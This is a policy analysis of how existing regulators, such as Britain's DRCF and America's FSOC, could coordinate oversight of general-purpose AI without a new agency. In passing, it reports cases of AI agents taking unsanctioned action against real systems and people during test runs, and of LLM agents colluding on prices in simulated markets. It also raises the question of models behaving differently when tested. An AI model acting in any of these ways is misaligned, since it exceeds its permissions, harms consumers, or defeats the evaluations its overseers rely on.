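# Overseeing general-purpose AI through existing regulators: coordination without a new agency

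## Why one AI model falls under many regulators

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. They include the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, such as filling in a form or moving money between accounts. The legal concept comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The Act describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and suitable for integration into many other systems.

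Banks, hospitals, broadcasters and shops may all use the same model, and most of them already answer to a regulator. Few countries have a regulator for the model itself. A government that wants to oversee the model can create a new agency, or it can ask its existing regulators to work together by talking informally, signing agreements, or joining a forum or a council. What those regulators can achieve together depends on what powers they already have, and over whom.

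The developer is the company that trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the model in its own product or service. Sometimes one company is both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot. The developer's choices in training largely fix what the model can do, while the deployer chooses what to use it for, what data to connect it to and which customers get access. As Schwab and colleagues point out, every product inherits the capabilities of its underlying model, and nobody can see all of them from any single product.

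Most legal duties fall on deployers. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including Britain and the EU, and found that four in five of the public bodies involved have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, whose developers build most of the leading models, so these figures describe countries that have to govern models made elsewhere.

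### Powers, overlaps and gaps

A regulator can do only what legislation allows. Its statute usually sets out whom it may supervise, which harms it may act against and which tools it may use, such as demanding documents, writing rules, fining a firm or withdrawing its licence. A sector regulator's powers come from a law about one industry, such as banking, or about one kind of harm, such as the misuse of personal data.

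Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates firms according to their activities. A firm needs permission to give investment advice or arrange loans as a business, whatever technology it uses. A developer that only rents a model to banks does neither, so it needs no such permission. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board requested, warns that under this approach general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight.

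An overlap is a matter over which two or more regulators have power, and a gap is a matter over which no regulator has adequate power. *Designing Agencies*, by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2011), traces both to two choices that a legislature makes. The first is exclusivity, meaning whether it empowers one agency or several. The second is completeness, meaning whether the power it grants covers a whole field of policy or only part of it. Where no agency has power, Gersen calls the result "underlap". A gap, as defined here, is slightly wider than underlap because it also includes dangers that a regulator may ask about but cannot order anyone to fix.

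Gersen adds that doubt about whether two agencies both have authority is closely related to doubt about whether either does. Applying an old statute to a new technology can therefore lead agencies to fight over jurisdiction or to neglect the technology. Agencies do not always seek more authority, and gaps sometimes arise because a regulator reads its own powers narrowly. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted before the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco before claiming that it could.

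"Overlap" also covers quite different situations. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) prefer the term "shared regulatory space" because agencies rarely duplicate each other exactly. Two American agencies enforce the same competition law. Other agencies divide a field by product, as in food safety, or pursue separate missions in the same place, as when park managers and border police work on the same land. Sometimes several agencies must all approve a project, which gives each a veto. General-purpose AI mostly resembles the case of separate missions, because a bank supervisor and a data protection authority want different things from the same product.

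### Why legislatures create overlaps, and what they cost

Agencies commonly share power. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count which found that the average American law delegates to almost three executive agencies and has about two and a half clauses that give more than one actor authority over the same activity.

One explanation in Freeman and Rossi is that Congress divides authority among agencies as a compromise. Suppose Congress wants a rule on car emissions. The environmental agency, acting alone, would choose a stricter rule than the House, the Senate and the President could all accept. The transport agency would protect carmakers more than all three could accept. If both agencies have a say, they may well settle on a rule in between that all three can accept. A new agency might reach the same result, but creating one is expensive and disturbs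 existing balances of power. Congressional committees also want a share of any new programme for the agencies they oversee, and members like to claim credit for one agency's successes while blaming another for failures. Some may simply want the expertise of several agencies.

Many overlaps in regulators' authority are accidental. Legislatures add powers one statute at a time, and Freeman and Rossi note that the result may be something nobody would vote for again. Overlaps in AI oversight seem mostly accidental too, since many of the responsible bodies predate the technology. This is mildly encouraging for coordination, because Freeman and Rossi expect legislators to resist it when they divided power on purpose but to be more willing to help when they did not.

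When regulators' responsibilities overlap, agencies spend time arguing over jurisdiction, firms face duplicate or contradictory demands, and the public cannot easily tell who is responsible. For example, fifteen federal agencies share responsibility for American food safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed that system in 2008 and found inconsistent oversight and poor coordination.

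Overlap is also useful, most obviously as a backup when one regulator misses a problem. Freeman and Rossi imagine a coastguard inspection that catches a fault on an oil rig after the offshore energy regulator has missed it. An industry also has to work harder to win over several regulators than one. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) suggest that Congress should have considered more overlap after the 2008 financial crisis, so that banks could not choose to answer only to the weakest supervisor.

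Overlapping regulators protect against one agency's failure only if each agency does its share. Gersen summarises a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication helps the legislature when the agencies' aims are far from its own. When their aims are close to the legislature's, the agencies rely on one another's effort and the outcome gets worse. A bank supervisor and a data protection authority, for example, could each assume that the other had examined an AI model, so the second regulator would add only paperwork.

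### A ladder of arrangements

Regulators who share a field can tie themselves together loosely or tightly. The table runs from the weakest arrangement to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Who decides if regulators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Officials talk and swap information | Each regulator for itself |
| Memorandum of understanding | A written agreement on how to cooperate, usually not legally binding | Each regulator for itself |
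| Standing forum | Regular meetings and joint projects, but no new legal powers | Each regulator for itself |
| Duty to consult | One regulator must seek another's view before it acts | The regulator that is acting |
| Council with legal powers | Members can take certain decisions together | The council, within its statute |
| Lead regulator | One regulator takes charge of a shared matter | The lead regulator |
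| Merged or new agency | One body holds the powers | The head of that body |

The first three rungs are useful even though they don't change who decides. One group of American officials met over lunch for twenty-five years to trade information and work out common approaches, and Freeman and Rossi credit both its informality and its long institutional memory. A memorandum can settle a recurring question with little effort. Under a 1954 agreement, for example, either the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission, but normally not both, brings a case over a prescription drug advertisement.

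Memoranda fail when an agency has a reason not to cooperate. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land, and nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year. Applicants still had to go from agency to agency. In 2009 the nine signed a new agreement that set deadlines and named a lead agency for each kind of project. But Freeman and Rossi observe that courts generally cannot enforce such agreements, and that an unhappy agency can block one by doing nothing. Forums have the same weakness, at least formally: the four members of the best-known one for AI, Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, cooperate voluntarily.

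Duties to consult vary in strength. The weakest require a regulator to ask for advice but let it ignore the answer. Stricter statutes make it publish a reply, or follow the advice unless doing so would conflict with its legal duties. The strictest require the other agency's consent. Even a procedural duty can constrain an agency. American agencies must consult the federal wildlife services on major projects that could harm endangered species, and an agency that disregards the advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so Freeman and Rossi say the duty can work as a veto. A strong duty to consult may constrain a regulator more than a weak council would, so any ranking of these coordination methods by strength is only approximate.

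Stronger arrangements normally require legislation. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for risks to the US financial system as a whole, while leaving most of the separate regulators in place. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that coordination by statute can make it unclear who in the executive branch is accountable for a decision. The strongest arrangements also exist in AI. For example, the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

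Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies cures fragmentation. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, but disputes over drug-trafficking cases persisted. They argue that a merger often turns disputes between agencies into disputes within one. Their argument is strongest where several agencies have power and use it badly. Better coordination can also close gaps left when each regulator thought another was acting. But it gives regulators no new powers, so it cannot close gaps where no statute covers the matter.

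### The bank's assistant

Suppose a British bank rents a general-purpose model from a developer with offices in London and uses it to build an assistant into the bank's app. The assistant reads a customer's transactions, answers questions about savings, suggests accounts and prepares transfers for the customer to approve. The bank writes the assistant's instructions and sets its limits. The developer trained the model, updates it occasionally and rents it to thousands of other companies.

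The FCA would have the most questions. As Mills stresses, firms stay responsible for their services when they use somebody else's model. The Consumer Duty already requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable. The FCA could demand test results, the name of the responsible executive, and records explaining why the assistant treated two similar customers differently. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, could ask what happens if the model stops working. Neither regulator can simply order the developer to retrain the model. The Treasury can designate a critical supplier to the financial sector for closer supervision, but it has not designated this developer.

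Data protection law applies to personal data in any industry. The Information Commissioner's Office could ask the bank to show its legal basis for giving the assistant transaction data, its assessment of the risks to customers, and its contract with the developer. It could also question the developer about personal data used to train the model.

The Competition and Markets Authority covers the whole economy too. It could investigate whether the assistant misleads customers about the bank's products, and since April 2025 it can fine a firm for breaking consumer law without going to court first. Under its competition powers, it could also examine whether the developer's terms make it too hard for banks to switch models. The FCA has competition powers over financial services as well.

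Ofcom, the online safety regulator, may have no role in overseeing the bank's assistant. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, mainly covers services on which users share content with each other and services that search across websites. A private assistant that draws on the bank's own information probably falls outside it. But if the bank lets the assistant search the web, or lets customers post its answers in a public forum, Ofcom could require the bank to assess the risk of illegal content.

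Suppose the bank's assistant steers less confident customers towards poor savings accounts. The FCA could treat this as a breach of the Consumer Duty, the competition authority as an unfair commercial practice, and the data protection authority as an unfair use of personal data. Because their remits overlap, the bank could face three investigations into the same fault, and each regulator might want a different fix.

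Other questions belong to none of them:

- Could somebody use the same model to break into computer systems, at the bank or anywhere else?
- Does the model behave the same way in use as it does when it is being tested?
- What did the developer change in the last update, and did it repeat its safety tests?
- Has a hospital or an insurer already seen the failure that the bank is about to have?

The bank cannot answer most of these questions, because it did not train the model and sees only its own use. A regulator might raise one of them. The FCA, for example, might ask how the bank checks new versions, but it is concerned only with harm to financial customers. The dangers are already real. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It describes nineteen events in ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action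 against real systems and people. Mills raises a related worry that many financial firms relying on similar models could make the same mistake at the same time, a pattern that no single firm can see.

A customer might instead put the same savings question to the developer's own chatbot. The model may be identical and the answer just as bad, but the developer may not be doing anything that the FCA regulates. In that case, the Consumer Duty would not apply, though the competition and data protection authorities would keep their powers. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and reports that around 26 percent trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to redress will not apply.

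The Mills Review recommends that the FCA study, within three to six months, the effect of large language models operating outside its regulatory boundary, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). It does not yet propose extending that boundary. PwC notes that the FCA would also consider new powers under existing legislation. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports a broader concern from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, who said regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still enough as AI becomes more capable.

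## The view that a voluntary forum of regulators is enough

Several governments have decided to leave general-purpose AI to their existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. In some of these countries, the regulators meet in a voluntary forum, such as Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

The view that a voluntary forum is enough assumes that existing regulators can oversee general-purpose AI and that they can coordinate their work voluntarily. Most advocates have argued only for the first assumption. Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, do so in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had made a similar case in 2023 in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, after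 senators heard calls for a new agency. She wanted Congress to focus on "making every agency an AI agency".

The US government now takes the same position. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House advises Congress that it "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on existing regulators with expertise in their subjects and on industry-led standards.

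### The argument for existing regulators

Advocates of this view focus on where AI causes harm. Montgomery writes that "AI's risk to society occurs at the point where it touches people," so she would regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. Corrigan and Daniels call AI systems "just tools that help people and organizations perform tasks". The same model may draft shopping lists and approve loans, but only its use in lending needs a financial regulator.

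A voluntary forum of regulators works less well for harms that can occur without a deployer. The nineteen incidents in the UK AI Security Institute's test runs happened before any bank or hospital was involved. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that Britain has governed the use of AI without regulating the development of the most advanced models. It proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for that development.

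The White House would hand such dangers to the security agencies. It asks Congress to make sure that those agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most capable models and plan for national security concerns, partly by consulting developers. But understanding a danger doesn't give an agency the power to make a developer fix it. The White House also wants to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress took all of this advice, developers would answer mainly to general law, industry standards and whatever they agreed with the security agencies.

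Advocates also argue that existing law already covers most uses of AI. Corrigan and Daniels give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which is required by statute to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and propellers, whether or not there is AI on board. They expect most regulators that check their statutes to find similar powers. Britain's four digital regulators similarly agree in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes".

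Aviation is a favourable example, though, because its regulator approves aircraft designs before they fly, and few other regulators have that much control over a product. Corrigan and Daniels concede that some uses of AI probably fall outside every agency's authority and may need new statutes. They also note that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, leaves the legality of some regulation in doubt. They reply that agencies should take stock of their powers first and then ask for specific additions, and that a new regulatory process would face legal challenges too. That is sensible advice for an agency with a small gap in its own field, but it helps less when the missing power is over a developer that no agency supervises.

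The argument from expertise is probably the most persuasive. Montgomery observes that the Federal Railroad Administration knows the railway industry and that a new AI agency would not. Corrigan and Daniels add that it is easier to teach specialists how AI works than to teach AI experts the details of every industry. This seems right for questions like whether an AI system is safe to use in railway signalling.

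The difficulty is that dozens of agencies would then need to recruit people who understand AI at the same time. Even Montgomery's plan therefore includes a new central body, an "AI Center of Competence" that would advise agencies without regulating anyone. Her comparison also assumes that a new agency would try to regulate railways, but an agency that only tested models would need to know very little about them. Her employer, IBM, also has a stake in the matter, because it develops AI and sells it to businesses, and rules about uses fall mostly on a developer's customers. She insists that her reasons come from historical precedent, not corporate self-interest.

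Finally, existing regulators can start now. Corrigan and Daniels say that agencies need not wait for a "hotly divided Congress", and Montgomery says a new agency would take years to set up. Critics can answer that temporary arrangements tend to last. Corrigan and Daniels claim the benefits "at least in the short term", and treat early action as a way to find out which new powers agencies need. Getting those powers depends on the legislature returning to the subject, and Britain offers some evidence on whether legislatures do.

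None of this yet makes the case for a forum, because Corrigan and Daniels, Montgomery, and the White House say little about what happens when three agencies want different changes to the same product. Britain has gone further in trying to answer that question.

### British policy since 2023

Britain relied on existing regulators well before ChatGPT. Ritchie and colleagues quote a July 2022 policy paper in which the government argued that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The government asked regulators to focus on high risks, coordinate with one another and prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new rules. It had already acknowledged drawbacks in its 2021 National AI Strategy, which listed inconsistent approaches across sectors and overlapping mandates that burden firms.

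ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made people worry that this was not enough, but the government kept its approach. According to the DRCF, the AI white paper of 2023 and the AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 both describe a principles-based system led by sector regulators. In 2023 the government also set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to monitor risks from advanced models, and held an international summit at Bletchley Park. It did not give anyone power over the development of those models.

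A new government took office in 2024 and promised to fill that gap, but it had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. In March 2026 an article on Mondaq relayed a Financial Times report that an AI bill looked unlikely in May's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation. The article's author thought this was why the DRCF had become so important to British AI policy. Supporters of existing regulators can fairly point out that anyone who waited for the bill would have waited at least two years, though the delay also shows how a temporary arrangement can become the policy.

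In 2019 the British government proposed a new regulator for online harms, but it later gave the powers to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. A country can therefore legislate for new powers without creating an agency. For AI development, Britain has so far neither legislated for new powers nor created an agency.

### How the DRCF works

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom founded the DRCF in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority had been an observer, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, and became a full member in April 2021. No member regulates health, medicines, transport or workplace safety.

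The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set out its goals of making its members' rules more coherent where they overlap, working on shared problems, and building skills. Other regulators can join if they have statutory powers over digital services and all the existing members agree. Any member can leave on three months' notice, or at the end of the current annual workplan if that is later.

The heads of the four regulators meet every quarter and elect one of themselves as chair for a year. They appoint the DRCF's chief executive, who proposes the budget and runs a programme of projects with a core team drawn from the regulators. Every project has a sponsor inside one of the regulators. Each April the heads agree and publish a workplan for the coming financial year, along with an annual report on the previous one.

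DRCF decisions about the workplan, strategy and budget should be unanimous. Even a unanimous decision "cannot direct or compel a DRCF member regulator", and each regulator remains accountable for its own functions. If the ICO and the FCA disagreed about the bank's assistant, the DRCF could arrange for them to discuss it but could not resolve the disagreement. Membership also doesn't change what information they can legally share with each other.

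The DRCF says that having no statutory remit helps its members respond quickly to new technology. It is small. The ICO's equal share of the 2022–23 budget was £81,754, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, which implies a total of about £327,000, excluding most staff costs. The ICO also lent three employees that year, and Ofcom paid for four full-time posts, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. By April 2025, when the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) came out, the core team had sixteen members under the chief executive, Kate Jones.

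### What the DRCF has produced on AI

The DRCF's most practical test so far was the AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot that ran for a year from April 2024. Companies with an innovative product could ask a question that involved at least two of the four regulators and receive one free, informal answer. One regulator led the drafting, and every regulator involved had to approve the text.

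The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives the results:

| AI and Digital Hub pilot | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full responses | 9 |
| Partial assistance | 11 |
| Target response time | 8 weeks |
| Actual response time for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days (about 13 to 24 weeks) |
| Anonymised case studies published | 8 |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

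That comes to roughly £63,000 for each organisation helped. This overstates the cost a little, because it includes setting up the service and because other companies could read the case studies. But it gives some sense of how much work it takes four regulators to write one joint answer.

The DRCF commissioned an outside evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services. By the DRCF's account, the evaluators praised the way the regulators ran the project, and applicants said they understood the rules better and felt more confident. One company made Britain a priority market after getting its advice. The evaluators also found that some applicants had expected faster answers. Reasons for the delays included differing approval procedures, guidance that regulators were still writing, and applicants' difficulty in stating their questions clearly. The DRCF admits that fully cohesive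 answers were an ambition "yet to be realised".

The pilot is decent evidence that regulators with different aims can agree on a text when nothing forces them to. It is also evidence against the claim that informal cooperation is quick, since even the fastest full answer took more than one and a half times as long as planned. Most of the applicants were small companies asking how to comply with the law, so the pilot shows little about how the DRCF would deal with a large developer that did not want to cooperate.

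The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub and adding other kinds of support. Instead, in October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one topic at a time and began with AI agents. The new hub asked for views on six questions, but A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF launches new Thematic Innovation Hub* (2025) notes that the DRCF did not intend to issue advice or guidance in reply. The hub also held a webinar, policy sessions, and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

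In April 2026 the DRCF published eight takeaways from these discussions (DRCF, 2026). Companies wanted the regulators to be consistent across a customer's whole journey. They worried about depending on a few model providers, whose failures could spread. They also wanted it to be clearer who is liable when an outside company's agent works inside their systems, and suggested checks on agents' identities and different levels of responsibility for different companies. The DRCF had moved from answering individual questions to collecting opinions, which reaches more companies but is less useful to a company with a specific legal problem.

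*The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, is the DRCF's most substantial work on the subject. Staff from the four regulators held workshops on how their powers might reinforce each other or clash in four possible futures, depending on how capable agents become and how widely people use them. To show how their remits overlap, they imagine a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds:

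- The ICO might ask whether a person is meaningfully involved when the assistant makes a significant decision about a customer, such as offering credit.
- The FCA might become involved if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance.
- Ofcom's online safety rules might apply if the assistant gathers information from several websites, because it could then count as a search engine.
- The CMA might look at refunds and unfair contract terms, or at whether the assistant had colluded with competitors on price.

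The regulators say that whether Ofcom's rules apply depends on the facts of each case. They do not rank the four concerns or name a lead regulator, so a retailer would learn whom to ask but not what to do if two regulators gave conflicting answers.

The regulators acknowledge what they do not know. When several agents work together, an error in one can spread to the others, making it hard to tell which company caused it. Agents may combine personal data from different sources, leaving it unclear who is legally responsible for it. A customer may not know where to complain. Organisations that responded to the DRCF asked it to clarify who is liable under its members' different laws, and to consider the responsibilities of the companies that develop the underlying models. The DRCF's main reply is that an organisation remains responsible for obeying the law however autonomous its agents are. This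 is clear enough for the retailer, but it leaves open what the developer of the retailer's model must do.

Collusion is an awkward case for the idea that harm comes from particular uses. The DRCF cites experiments in simulated markets in which agents built on large language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. Agents in real markets may behave differently, but if retailers' agents did the same, each could look harmless on its own while customers paid too much. The CMA can investigate collusion, and the DRCF accepts that regulators may need new tools to detect it.

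*The Future of Agentic AI* is a discussion paper and does not set policy for any of the forum's four regulators. It leaves out broader social and environmental concerns because they fall outside the regulators' remits. A forum of regulators naturally works on problems its members are already responsible for, so its members are unlikely to take charge of a problem that none of them covers.

The rest of the DRCF's work on AI is mostly research. In 2024–25 it surveyed 750 organisations that develop or use generative AI, and 4,000 consumers. It found that 92 percent of the consumers had heard of generative AI and 70 percent wanted developers to do more to stop their tools producing harmful content. The DRCF estimates that doing its AI research jointly saved each regulator about £200,000. In the same year the ICO and the CMA jointly stated that their rules allow both open and closed releases of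 foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose AI. That statement is unusually direct for the DRCF because it addresses a choice that developers make.

The DRCF's evidence of wider influence is weaker. *Delivering impact through cooperation* (2024) relies largely on a survey of the members' own staff, comments from outside organisations and a count of more than 160 publications that mention the forum. This evidence shows that people have heard of the forum and value it, but not whether any AI product became safer.

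For 2026–27 the DRCF (2026) plans research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing them, and a "Research Lab" to coordinate its members' studies. It began in June by asking for views on which risks consumers will accept and what tools could keep risks tolerable, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026). The DRCF (2025) also announced an £800,000 government grant to develop a digital library that would bring its members' rules together for companies. Of these projects, the review of regulatory measures could matter most for general-purpose AI, if the four regulators use it to identify powers that none of them has.

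### Forums in other countries

Australia's version is the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG. Its four members regulate competition and consumer protection, communications and media, privacy, and online safety. The chair rotates, each member pays its own costs, and DP-REG's published terms of reference impose no legally binding obligations. They also exclude cyber security and cybercrime. This is a serious limit for general-purpose AI, since help with hacking is one of the main dangers of a capable model. DP-REG's members have published working papers on large language models and on models that handle images and sound as well as text. For 2026–28, DP-REG plans to improve the systems its members use to share information.

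Canada's regulators set up a similar forum in June 2023, and the country's Copyright Board joined the next year. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* lists publications including a 2025 paper on synthetic media and a 2026 paper on principles for developing and using AI. The 2026 paper goes further than much of the DRCF's work by covering development as well as use, but the Canadian forum cannot require developers to follow its principles.

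The Dutch and Irish forums also bring together competition, data protection and media regulators. The Dutch forum includes the financial markets authority as well, and the Irish forum includes the communications regulator. But the European Commission oversees the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so the forums' members can concentrate on how companies use the models. These forums are therefore weak evidence that a voluntary forum is enough on its own.

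Australia and India are closer to the British position. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 builds on existing laws and regulators, although the government had earlier proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. India's AI Governance Guidelines, published a month before, argued that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that the country did not need a separate AI law yet. The guidelines also proposed a central group to coordinate policy across government, rather than leaving coordination entirely to the regulators. Both governments, like Britain's, have backed AI safety institutes that study the models but cannot order developers to change them.

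## The view that regulators need a council with legal powers

A voluntary forum acts only when all its members want to. That is usually enough for research and joint statements, which take no authority away from anyone. The forum is less reliable when one regulator has to give way to another or take on work outside its usual duties, because that regulator can decline and no one is responsible for asking it to explain.

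Supporters of a statutory council, one set up by legislation, want the law to make somebody responsible for watching for dangers across every sector, and to make each regulator answer for what it does about them. The council wouldn't need the power to give orders. The law might only require members to reply in writing to its warnings, or it might let the council decide some matters by vote. The regulators would keep their own inspectors, investigations and fines, so this falls well short of a new agency.

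### The House of Lords proposal

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021) recommended turning the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with "the power to resolve conflicts by directing its members". An independent chair and other independent members would have settled disputes between regulators and answered to Parliament. Other regulators with a large interest in digital services would have joined the board. Member regulators would have been legally required to cooperate and consult one another, and could have shared powers and regulated jointly. The committee did not want to merge any regulators, because it feared a single body could become unmanageable.

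The committee had asked for something similar in 2019, before the DRCF existed. Its proposed Digital Authority would have instructed regulators to deal with particular problems and told Parliament when a problem fell outside every regulator's remit. By 2021 the committee thought the DRCF was useful but too weak. Witnesses warned that the forum could dissolve at short notice and that, without an independent chair, it was open to an imbalance of power between members. The committee also saw a risk that technology companies would play regulators off against each other. For example, one regulator may favour encryption because it protects privacy, while another may want less of it because it makes children harder to protect.

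The committee also complained about accountability. Each DRCF member answers only for itself, so Parliament could question a regulator about its own part in a compromise but had nobody to question about the compromise as a whole.

The regulators partly agreed. The House of Lords Library notes that the DRCF's three founders acknowledged the "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" in April 2021 and suggested that the government give them duties to consult and cooperate. They did not ask for a body that could overrule them. A joint parliamentary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill went further. One of its members told the Lords that the committee had backed both the statutory footing and the power to direct, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022).

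The government rejected the board in March 2022. It said a board with such powers would "inappropriately delegate power to manage trade-offs between regulators", a task it thought belonged to ministers and Parliament. In the Lords debate that July, the minister Lord Parkinson added that a board would make it less clear who was responsible for what, and that the DRCF could move faster without a statute. He preferred narrower measures, such as letting Ofcom share information with other regulators for its online safety work. He also expected coordination to become a major concern once the government developed its policy on AI.

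The government's best argument is about trade-offs, because regulators are unelected and choosing between privacy and child safety is partly a political decision. But Parliament can't settle every such conflict in advance. Stephen Almond of the ICO told the committee that companies can introduce a new product in weeks or months, while changing legislation takes years. The government's argument about speed now looks weaker, because the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub took much longer than planned to answer companies' questions.

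### How the 2008 crisis led to a council

Most of the evidence on statutory councils comes from finance. Before 2008, American financial regulators mostly looked at the soundness of particular firms or at conduct in particular markets. None was responsible for monitoring the financial system as a whole.

The insurer AIG showed why that mattered. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, and a small federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised the parent company. Another AIG subsidiary had sold banks protection against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt without setting aside enough money to pay claims. When debt backed by American mortgages lost value, AIG could not pay what it owed. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in September 2008, largely because its failure would have spread to the banks that relied on it.

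Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists its purposes under the Act: to identify risks to the stability of the American financial system, to respond to emerging threats, and to end investors' expectation that the government will rescue large firms. The risks can come from outside the financial industry, which in principle lets FSOC study AI developers.

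The Act that created FSOC also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so Congress did not use the council as a substitute for a new agency.

FSOC has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the others are the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. Five more members, including three state officials, advise without voting. Most decisions need a simple majority. The most intrusive ones, such as designating a company for closer supervision, need two-thirds of the voting members then in office (seven when every seat is filled), including the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore veto them.

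FSOC's main powers are to collect data, recommend stricter rules, suggest how members should settle disputes over jurisdiction, designate nonbank financial companies and payment systems for closer supervision, and set aside consumer protection rules that would endanger the financial system.

The Act also makes the members answer to Congress. FSOC must report every year on emerging threats and the results of its formal recommendations. Each voting member must sign a statement either affirming that everyone is taking all reasonable steps to protect the financial system or setting out what else they should do. In 2025 nine members signed the same statement, which called for more action but only in general terms: agencies should fully address the report's recommendations and keep implementing the law. The duty gives Congress a list of people to question, but it does little if members sign a common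 text and Congress doesn't question them.

### Weaker and stronger councils

Other governments have given their stability councils quite different powers.

Australia's Council of Financial Regulators has no legal powers. It brings together the central bank, the Treasury, the regulator of banks and insurers, and the regulator of companies and markets. The governor of the central bank chairs it, and each member acts under its own statute. Legally it is very close to the DRCF, but its members all work in finance and one of them, the Treasury, is a government department.

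The European Systemic Risk Board covers the whole EU, and the president of the European Central Bank usually chairs its meetings. The board can issue warnings and recommendations to governments and supervisors, and can make them public. Its recommendations are not binding, but recipients must either act on them or explain why they have not.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has stronger powers. It can make recommendations to the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority and require them to comply or explain why they haven't. It can also give them binding directions, but only over specific tools that Parliament has approved, such as limits on mortgages that are large relative to a borrower's income.

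| Council | Basis in law | What it can require of regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Financial Regulators (Australia) | None | Nothing |
| European Systemic Risk Board | EU regulation | Follow a recommendation or explain why not |
| FSOC (United States) | Dodd-Frank Act | Follow a formal recommendation or explain why not; it can also block some consumer protection rules |
| Financial Policy Committee (Britain) | Act of Parliament | Obey directions over approved tools |

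The example of the Financial Policy Committee weakens the British government's case against a Digital Regulation Board. When ministers refused to let a board direct the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the committee had already been able to direct one of them, the Financial Conduct Authority, for almost nine years. Parliament kept control of the trade-offs by choosing the committee's tools in advance. It could do the same for a digital board if it could say beforehand which tools the board would need, though that is harder for AI than for mortgages.

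### FSOC's record on AI

FSOC has made findings about AI and a few recommendations. It has announced no binding step.

FSOC first warned about AI in December 2023, under Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, when its annual report listed financial firms' use of AI among the financial system's weak points, according to the U.S. Treasury. One of the concerns behind the warning came from Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He thought that firms relying on the same underlying model might all make similar decisions, "and they may not even know it", according to American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI*. FSOC recommended that regulators and firms build up their expertise and monitor the technology, and it held a conference on AI and financial stability in June 2024.

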